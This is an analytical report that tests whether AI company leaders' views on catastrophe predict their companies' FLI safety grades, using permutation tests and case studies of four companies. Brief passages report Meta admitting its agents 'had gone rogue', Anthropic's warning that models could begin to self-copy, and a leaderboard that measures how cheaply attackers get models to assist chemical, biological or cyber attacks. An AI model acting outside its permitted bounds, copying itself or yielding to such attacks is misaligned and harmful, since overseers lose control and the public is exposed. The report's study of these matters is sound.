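The hypothesis compares warning leaders with skeptical ones, but "the rest" in the table also includes the silent leaders. Leaving them out weakens the evidence. Under Coding A, the four warning companies lead Meta and Mistral by about 1.1 points, nearly the same gap as before, but 2 of the 15 possible groupings (13%) give a gap at least as large. Under Coding B, the gap is 0.87, and 4 of 21 groupings (19%) give one at least as large.

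The result also depends on whose views count at Google and Meta. If only the heads of parent companies counted, Google DeepMind would leave Coding A's warning group, the gap would fall to 0.88, and 7 of 84 groupings would produce a gap at least that large. If the heads of laboratories counted at both companies, Google DeepMind would stay in the group and Meta would join it. The warning companies would then be exactly the five US-owned ones, so no calculation could separate leaders' views from nationality.

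Removing xAI has the largest effect, raising the gap under Coding A to 1.54. No other grouping of the remaining eight companies produces a gap that large, which is the best result the test can give. But this result depends on excluding xAI, the worst counterexample to the hypothesis.

### Why the explanations are hard to separate

| Company | Score | Warning, Coding A | Warning, Coding B | US-owned | Large | Closed flagship |
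|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zhipu | 0.88 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | No | No | No |
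| Mistral | 0.33 | No | No | No | No | No |

The last two columns are identical because every large company had a closed flagship model when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) graded it, and every small company had an open one. The gap of 1.07 between large and small companies is therefore also the gap between companies with closed and open flagships, so these scores can't be used to separate the effect of size from that of openness.

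Jurisdiction and release policy overlap almost as completely. The US-owned group and the closed-model group differ by one company, Alibaba Cloud, whose top Qwen models had been closed since late 2025. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* suggests that Alibaba kept them closed to earn revenue. Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 is much closer to the 0.56 average of the three small open-weight developers than to the US-owned group's 1.78. That favours nationality over both size and closed weights as the explanation, but a single company could be unusual for many reasons.

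Under Coding A, Meta is the only company that can be used to separate the effect of leaders' views from that of nationality. Meta should score like the foreign companies, which average 0.64, if only views matter, and like the other American companies, which average 1.90, if only nationality matters. Its score of 1.32 is almost exactly halfway between those averages.

One entry in FLI's evidence, probably outdated, lists Meta's flagship as open. Counting it that way would take Meta out of the closed group and reduce that group's lead over the open group from 1.07 to 0.94. Of the 126 groupings, 8 would then give a lead at least that large.

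Release policies have changed since FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that in August 2026 Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first of its top-tier Max models that anyone could download, although the open version handles only text. On 15 October Meta released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta had promised in August to release.

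These releases could make a future comparison harder. If FLI's next edition graded Alibaba Cloud on an open model and the five American companies on closed ones, the US-owned and closed-model groups would be the same five companies. If FLI graded Meta on an open model too, the closed-model group would be Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, the same four that are warning companies under Coding A. It would then be impossible to separate leaders' views from release policy, and no easier to separate them from nationality.

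### Comparing companies of the same nationality

A fairer test of leaders' views compares American companies only with other American companies, and foreign ones only with foreign ones. Under Coding A, four of the five US-owned companies, all but Meta, have warning leaders, and none of the foreign companies do. The test therefore only varies which American company lacks a warning leader, which gives five possible arrangements. The warning group does at least as well as it actually did in two of the five, when the company without a warning leader is Meta or xAI.

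Coding B allows more combinations because one of the four foreign companies also has a warning leader. Five choices among the American companies and four among the foreign ones make 20 combinations. Five of these do at least as well as the real combination, counting the real one itself. The other four leave out xAI instead of Meta, and each gives the foreign warning label to a different foreign company.

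The same method can hold size and release policy fixed, or test whether nationality matters among companies whose leaders have similar views.

| What the test compares | What it holds fixed | Coding A | Coding B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' views | US ownership | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Leaders' views | Size and release policy | 3 of 15 (20%) | 5 of 45 (11%) |
| US ownership | Leaders' views | 1 of 5 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

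There is little sign that leaders' views help explain the scores once nationality is held fixed. The evidence for nationality is somewhat stronger when leaders' views are held fixed, but it is not conclusive.

These tests could hardly have supported the hypothesis. Coding A allows only five combinations, so the lowest possible figure was 1 of 5, or 20%, even if Zuckerberg's skepticism had lowered Meta's grade by two full letters. The lowest possible figure under Coding B was 1 of 20, or 5%. The results therefore don't support the hypothesis among companies of the same nationality, but they are very weak evidence against it.

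Among the American companies, those whose leaders warn of catastrophic risk still average 0.58 more than Meta, about half the original gap of 1.13. An effect of 0.58 would matter a great deal if it were real.

### Confounder or mediator

Holding a factor fixed is right if it influences both leaders' views and safety work (a confounder), but can be wrong if leaders' views affect safety work through it (a mediator).

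Meta's policy on open weights could be either. In the first case, Meta's commercial strategy comes first:

commercial strategy → skeptical statements

commercial strategy → open weights → less safety work

Meta makes most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to give models away. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, writes that the Llama models gave Meta influence over other developers even as rivals earned more by selling access to theirs. A company with that strategy has a reason to tell the public that open models are safe, and less reason to build controls that stop working once someone downloads the weights. Zuckerberg's skepticism could therefore coincide with a low safety score without causing it, so a fair comparison would hold the release policy fixed.

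In the second case, Zuckerberg's view of the risk comes first:

skeptical view → open weights → less safety work

In 2024, his main worry was that an untrustworthy government or company would have the strongest AI. In August 2026, he published a 6,500-word essay arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI. Someone who fears concentrated power more than AI escaping human control has a good reason to release a model's weights, after which the company can't monitor or withdraw the model. Comparing Meta only with companies that have the same release policy would therefore leave out part of his view's effect.

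Under Coding A, the six companies with closed flagships are the four whose leaders warn of catastrophic risk, plus Meta and Alibaba Cloud. Those four average about 0.8 more than the other two, compared with 1.13 more than all the others. The difference of about 0.3 is not an effect of leaders' views if release policy is a confounder, but if release policy is a mediator, the difference is part of that effect, and leaving it out understates how much leaders matter.

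Meta's recent history points more towards a commercial explanation. In April 2026 it made its best model proprietary, offering only a "private preview" to selected partners, which Fortune (2026) called even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. The Next Web (2026) read the move as a way to keep Meta's technical advances from rivals trying to close a capability gap. Six months later, Meta released the weights of a later version. Zuckerberg's public view of catastrophic risk had changed much less than the policy. Nolan suggests that the return to openness may also have been an attempt to regain momentum after recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that Meta wanted to reassure investors.

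But when Meta closed Muse Spark, it said it hoped to open future versions, and it later did. A leader with a settled preference for openness might also keep one model closed for a while for business reasons. Release policy at Meta is probably partly a confounder and partly a mediator, and the scores can't show how much of each.

Legal structure raises the same difficulty where founders chose it because they feared AI. Nationality is more likely to be a confounder, because few founders pick a country based on their views about extinction. Tests that hold US ownership fixed are therefore fairer than those that hold release policy fixed, and leaders' views explain the least in them. These tests are still not perfectly fair, because a leader who helps pass a safety law changes what the jurisdiction requires.

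### What nine companies can and cannot show

The nine companies are enough to show that a leader who warns of catastrophe doesn't guarantee a safer company than a skeptical leader does. xAI's leader warns of catastrophe and Meta's is skeptical, yet xAI scores half as much as Meta. The nine companies also give a rough answer to whether someone can judge a company by what its leader says. Under Coding A, there are 20 ways to pair a company whose leader warns of catastrophe with one whose leader doesn't, and the warning leader's company scores higher in 17 of them. Coding B also gives 17 out of 20.

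A rule like that can be useful without explaining anything, so its users don't need to worry about confounders. But guessing that the American company scores higher is right in 18 out of 20 pairs, and finding out who owns a company takes less work than reading ten years of interviews. Among American companies, where nationality can't separate them, predicting the higher scorer from the leaders' words is right in three out of four pairs, with xAI and Meta the exception.

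Nine companies are too few for a regression, the usual way to estimate each factor's effect while holding the others fixed. It would have to estimate a baseline and separate effects for views, nationality, size and release policy from only nine scores. It couldn't separate the effects of size and release policy at all, because both divide the companies into the same groups.

The nine companies are also not independent of one another. They hire one another's researchers and copy one another's frameworks, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. If the same small community shaped all three of the top-scoring companies, their high scores are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

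No published statistical study appears to test whether AI leaders' views on catastrophe predict their companies' safety investment. The nearest published comparison groups developers by country. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents, found that half referred to an AI safety framework, but only one of the five from companies incorporated in China did. It cautions that the Chinese companies may not document their compliance in public. If that one agent is among the 15 with a framework, picking five of the 30 at random would yield at most one with a framework about 16% of the time. Chance could therefore plausibly explain the difference, even though the sample is more than three times as large as FLI's.

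One larger sample, Stanford CRFM's transparency index, covers 13 companies, including five that FLI doesn't grade (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM, Midjourney and Writer). Using it would first require classifying those five companies' leaders, who may have had little reason to discuss catastrophe because several of the companies are not competing to build the most capable general-purpose models.

A few well-matched pairs of companies would be more useful than a longer list. Suppose researchers found five pairs, each alike in country, size and business model but with one warning leader and one skeptical one. If leaders' views made no difference, the chance that the warning leader's company would have the higher measured safety investment in all five pairs would be 1 in 2⁵ = 32, or 3.1%. Ten companies chosen this way could provide better evidence about cause than the present nine. There are too few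 frontier companies to form five such pairs, but the same company before and after it changes leaders, or its leader changes their mind, is close to a matched pair.

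## What happened when leaders or their views changed

Comparing Meta in 2026 with Meta in 2025 avoids much of the trouble of comparing Meta with Anthropic. In both years Meta was a huge American company that lived on advertising and answered to Mark Zuckerberg, so none of these facts can explain why its safety grade changed. As a formula, a company's score in one edition of the Index is

score = company + edition + b × leader's view + chance.

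"Company" stands for everything lasting about it, such as its country and its founders. "Edition" stands for how strictly that edition's reviewers graded everyone, and b is the effect that the hypothesis predicts. Subtracting one edition from the next gives

change in score = change in edition + b × change in view + chance.

Comparing a company with itself across two editions removes the company term. Subtracting the change at another company between the same two editions also removes the edition term. But the result still includes the effects of anything else that changed at the company in those months, and a lot changed at these companies.

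### Management research on chief executives

*Upper Echelons* (Hambrick and Mason, 1984) sets out the theory behind the hypothesis. Managers face more information than anyone can absorb, so they look at some of it, notice part of what they look at, and interpret that part through their experience and values. Values also affect decisions directly, because two managers can agree on what an option will do and still want different things. The paper offers predictions but no new data. Hambrick and Mason expected the whole top team to matter, not just the chief executive, which is relevant to Meta.

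In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tested whether individual managers affect what companies do. They followed about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two large American companies between 1969 and 1999. After accounting for each company's usual behavior, its circumstances and the year, they found that managers often seemed to carry habits in investment, acquisitions, borrowing and research spending from one employer to the next.

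Their design has a weakness that also affects the AI cases. Boards don't hire at random. A board that wants lower costs hires a manager who will cut them, and the cuts then look like the manager's doing even though the board would have found someone else to make them.

*Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013) came closest to the question about AI. It measured the politics of 249 chief executives by their political donations in the ten years before they got the job. Companies with more liberal chief executives made greater advances in corporate social responsibility, which is voluntary work on matters such as the environment and employees' welfare. The link was stronger where the chief executive had more power. Liberal chief executives also kept this work up when profits were poor, while conservative ones did it mainly when the company could afford it.

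The donations came before the job, so they were probably not meant to promote the company. Given the finding about power, Musk's fear of extinction should show up more clearly at xAI than almost anywhere else, because he has unusual control over it.

### Four editions of the Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has graded AI companies four times, beginning with its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

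| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
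| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | | | | F (0.33) |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Evidence up to | 27 November 2024 | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |

The last two editions are the easiest to compare. According to the Future of Life Institute, the summer 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two on current harms, covering safety incidents and military use. One reviewer joined the panel and two left. The panel changed more over all four editions, and only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell served every time.

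The first edition also lowered a company's transparency grade by one step if the company didn't engage with the survey. A step is worth about 0.3 in one of six domains, or 0.05 overall, so this rule explains little of the large rises in 2025.

Changes in grading method may have had larger effects at other companies. Between the summer and winter editions of 2025, Zhipu's score rose by 0.50 and DeepSeek's by 0.65, though neither company's leader is known to have changed his mind about catastrophic risk in those five months. In the summer, the Future of Life Institute had cautioned that it was grading companies on norms of self-governance that are less common in China. The winter edition came with background on Chinese regulation, which may account for part of the gain.

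The companies' ranks exaggerate the change that followed. In the winter edition, only 0.19 points separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba Cloud in eighth. Meta would still have climbed from sixth to fourth in the summer of 2026 if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the scores of the companies just above it fell.

### Meta

In 2025 Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang in charge of Meta's AI work. Yann LeCun, the company's best-known skeptic, left in November. *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's announcement of its newest flagship models, dates the start of a "ground-up overhaul" of the company's AI efforts to about August 2025. Meta's score then rose by 0.22, while the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fell by 0.01 to 0.07. The Future of Life Institute writes that its reviewers noticed a shift in Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI after the "leadership reshuffle".

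The domain grades show which areas accounted for the gain. The table also includes xAI because it declined over the same months.

| Domain | Meta, winter 2025 | Meta, summer 2026 | xAI, winter 2025 | xAI, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D | D+ | D | D- |
| Current Harms | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | D | D+ | D | F |
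| Information Sharing | D- | D+ | C | D |
| Answered the survey | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Meta's largest gain was in Information Sharing, where FLI counts whether a company answers its survey and what its leaders say about extreme risk. According to FLI's president, Max Tegmark, Meta was the only American company that hadn't answered as of December 2025 (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). LeCun's departure could have helped the grade too, by removing a prominent voice that ridiculed the danger, and neither change requires Meta to run more tests.

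Excluding Information Sharing and Governance, the average of Meta's letter grades rose only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.93. Its grades for testing and for its safety framework improved, but its grade for current harms fell in the edition that began to count safety incidents.

Meta's framework did improve, and the timing fits Wang's arrival, since a new team would need some months to write one. But California's SB 53 took effect between the two editions, and Meta switched its best model from open to closed in the same month that it published the framework. The law probably affected Meta more than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which already did most of what it requires. It can't be the whole explanation, because xAI was under the same law and got worse. The switch to a closed model is harder to rule out as a cause, because it coincided with the new framework and no other company made the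 same switch.

Another possible cause of Meta's changes is advice from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In its winter edition, FLI urged Meta to complete the survey, disclose more about its evaluations and be more careful about releasing weights. Six months later Meta had done all three, at least for its flagship model. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. He has an interest in believing this, but Meta's conduct is consistent with it.

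Meta's models also became more capable, so it had more to test for. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found in July that the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold before safeguards were applied, though not for loss of control. Meta's rules require it to add safeguards before releasing such a model. A company with weaker models could have kept the same framework and never had to act on it.

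The improvement in reporting has lasted, whatever caused it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) came out on 28 April, 20 days after the model it describes. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) followed on 3 June, the day FLI stopped collecting evidence, and the report on Muse Spark 1.1 came out on 9 July. The Muse Wonder announcement of 12 October has a section on safety and links to a model card. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the protections for agents that act for their users. Meta kept reporting after FLI had finished grading, but all four releases came after SB 53 began to require such reports.

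In August, Meta also became the third major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to admit that its agents had gone rogue, according to Osmonbekov (2026), *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*. Disclosing this bad outcome was good practice.

Zuckerberg's position has barely changed. The day after the Muse Wonder launch, Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, reported that he had again rejected a coordinated slowdown. Meta therefore improved under a skeptical leader. If Wang's arrival caused the improvement, that supports Hambrick and Mason's view that the top team matters, and it is a reason not to judge a company by its chief executive's statements. The teams that signed Meta's safety reports include one from the new AI division, which suggests that the reorganisation mattered. Wang's fear of catastrophe may not have mattered, since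 any competent new head might have set up such a team before releasing a more powerful model.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei became more alarmed in public in 2026, yet Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. His January essay came only weeks before the new policy took effect, and the warnings have continued. Forlini notes that on 12 October Anthropic suggested AI models could begin to copy themselves "within months". If fear led companies to bind themselves more tightly, we would expect Anthropic to have strengthened its commitments.

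Anthropic defends the change by arguing that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped and the others didn't, the least careful ones would set the pace. The careful developer would also lose the ability to study the most advanced models, and therefore much of its influence over rivals and governments.

Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's models carry a 2% chance of catastrophe and everyone else's together carry 10%, for a total of roughly 12%. If Anthropic paused, its 2% would be removed, but the others' risk might rise. Total risk would increase if theirs rose to 13% and decrease if it rose only to 11%. Whether a pause would help therefore depends on how rivals would respond, which nobody has measured.

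Zuckerberg's refusal to join a slowdown supports Anthropic's pessimism about rivals. Forlini calls this a "weakest link" problem, in which a slowdown works only as well as its least cooperative member allows. But the refusal doesn't show that Meta would have become more reckless if Anthropic alone had stopped, which the argument depends on.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers reject the argument. One of them judged that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel reasons that if every company relaxes its rules when a rival does, all of them end up with the standards of the worst. It wants the promise to pause restored as a red line that doesn't depend on what competitors do. A unilateral promise is most useful when competition is fierce, because managers are then most tempted to keep going.

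The order of events supports only part of this criticism. OpenAI added its clause about competitors in April 2025, and Google DeepMind had also softened its wording before Anthropic dropped the pause, so Anthropic's decision can't have caused either change. Meta replaced "Stop" in its framework six weeks after Anthropic's new policy took effect, so Anthropic could have influenced that change, though Meta had probably begun drafting earlier. Most of the damage may be still to come, because Anthropic had been the best example of a company that promised to stop, and legislators and rivals' safety teams can no longer cite it.

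The grades don't reflect how harsh the criticism was. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the edition that covered the retreat, and its overall score fell by only 0.01. Reviewers credited its detailed thresholds, its dedicated risk officer and the outside reviews of its risk reports, which evidently outweighed the loss of its promise to pause. The grade is therefore a poor guide for anyone who considers that promise the most important part of a safety framework.

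The case also exposes a weakness in the hypothesis, which assumes that a leader who fears AI more will accept more limits. A leader who also fears rivals may decide that staying ahead is safest, and spend more on safety research while refusing to promise a pause. A leader who cared only about winning would also refuse and would give the same reasons, so an outsider can't tell the two apart from the policy alone.

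### xAI

Musk's view of the risk stayed the same, so it can't explain why xAI's score rose from 0.75 to 1.23 and then fell to 0.65. The fall from fourth place to seventh coincided with SpaceX's takeover, xAI's decision not to answer the survey, and the departure of the co-founder who led research and safety.

xAI's later decline may owe more to the survey than to the scandal over Grok's sexual images. The company already had an F for current harms in the winter of 2025, before the worst of that scandal. Judging by the letter grades, about three-quarters of its decline after that came from Governance and Information Sharing, where it lost a full letter each. Whistleblowing is the subject of 16 of the survey's 35 questions and three of the four Governance indicators, so a company that stops answering leaves reviewers with little to credit there. In 2024, xAI and Zhipu were the only companies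 to answer the survey's specific questions.

Even so, xAI's silence probably does not fully explain its lower grades, because its grades for testing and for its framework also fell, and both rest largely on published documents. Outside testing also points to a weakness in its model's safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models from companies whose leaders all warn of catastrophe. It measured what an attacker would have to spend to get each model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave way for less than $300, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

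Chin and colleagues' finding about power makes xAI harder to dismiss, because nobody at the company could have stopped Musk from hiring more safety staff or delaying a launch. Either his fear of AI has little influence on how he runs xAI, or he thinks the way to reduce the danger is to build a competing model quickly. He has also had other companies to run, so he may have paid little attention to xAI's safety budget.

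### OpenAI

Altman's tone softened in 2025, and OpenAI's score fell slightly in the summer of 2026, from 2.31 to 2.28. This lowered its grade from C+ to C because the cutoff is 2.3, so the lower grade is weak evidence of a connection to his change in tone.

Over the longer period, the relationship is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. OpenAI's score rose from 1.32 in December 2024 to 2.31 a year later, the largest increase of any company in the Index, while Altman's tone softened.

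Part of that rise reflects greater openness, which can increase even while a company's safety staff is shrinking. OpenAI declined to take part in the first edition and answered the survey in full for the second. By then it was also the only company to have published its whistleblowing policy, though it did so only after the press exposed restrictive terms it had imposed on staff. The Future of Life Institute also credited OpenAI with actual safety work, testing models before adding safeguards, but the institute told it to rebuild the safety teams it had lost.

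The softer tone fits OpenAI's political activity better than its safety grades. Leading the Future, the anti-regulation group that OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped fund, launched in August 2025 (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). By October 2026, the group was reporting no new donations for the latest quarter, and Altman had returned to warning about recklessness.

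That reversal could be a better test than the earlier softening, because OpenAI's conduct and Altman's tone changed within weeks of each other. The company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in the same month that he backed a slower pace. But in August it had broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. The Index has not yet covered these months.

### The four cases together

The chief executive's public view and the company's score did not move together as the hypothesis predicts at any of the four companies. Anthropic's score did not change as Amodei grew more alarmed, and OpenAI's rose as Altman grew calmer. Musk and Zuckerberg said much the same as before, while xAI's score nearly halved and Meta's rose by a fifth. A change in a chief executive's public view is therefore a poor guide to the company's next score.

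These score changes may not mean much. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's scores have changed by an average of 0.49 from one edition to the next, with no known change in either leader's views. Meta's gain of 0.22 is less than half of that, and xAI's fall of 0.52 is about the same size. The Chinese companies' scores are probably noisier because reviewers have less information about them, and the top three companies' scores barely moved between the last two editions. Meta's gain is large compared with the top three's changes but small compared with the Chinese companies' changes, so it is weak evidence either way.

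Comparing a company with itself over time removes the effects of its country and business model, but it also removes any lasting effect of its founders' beliefs. If Amodei's fears shaped whom Anthropic hired in its first years and how it set up its board, they could explain why it has led every edition, and a study of changes since 2024 would miss this. The four cases count against the idea that companies follow their leaders' changes of tone, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it matters who founded a company and why.

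All four companies also kept the same chief executive throughout, whereas Bertrand and Schoar's method depends on a change of leader. Google DeepMind may provide such a change now that Demis Hassabis is its chair. If someone else makes the decisions about budgets and launches, later grades could show whether the laboratory changes without him. Meta's leadership changed one level below the chief executive, which suggests also recording who runs safety and research at that level.
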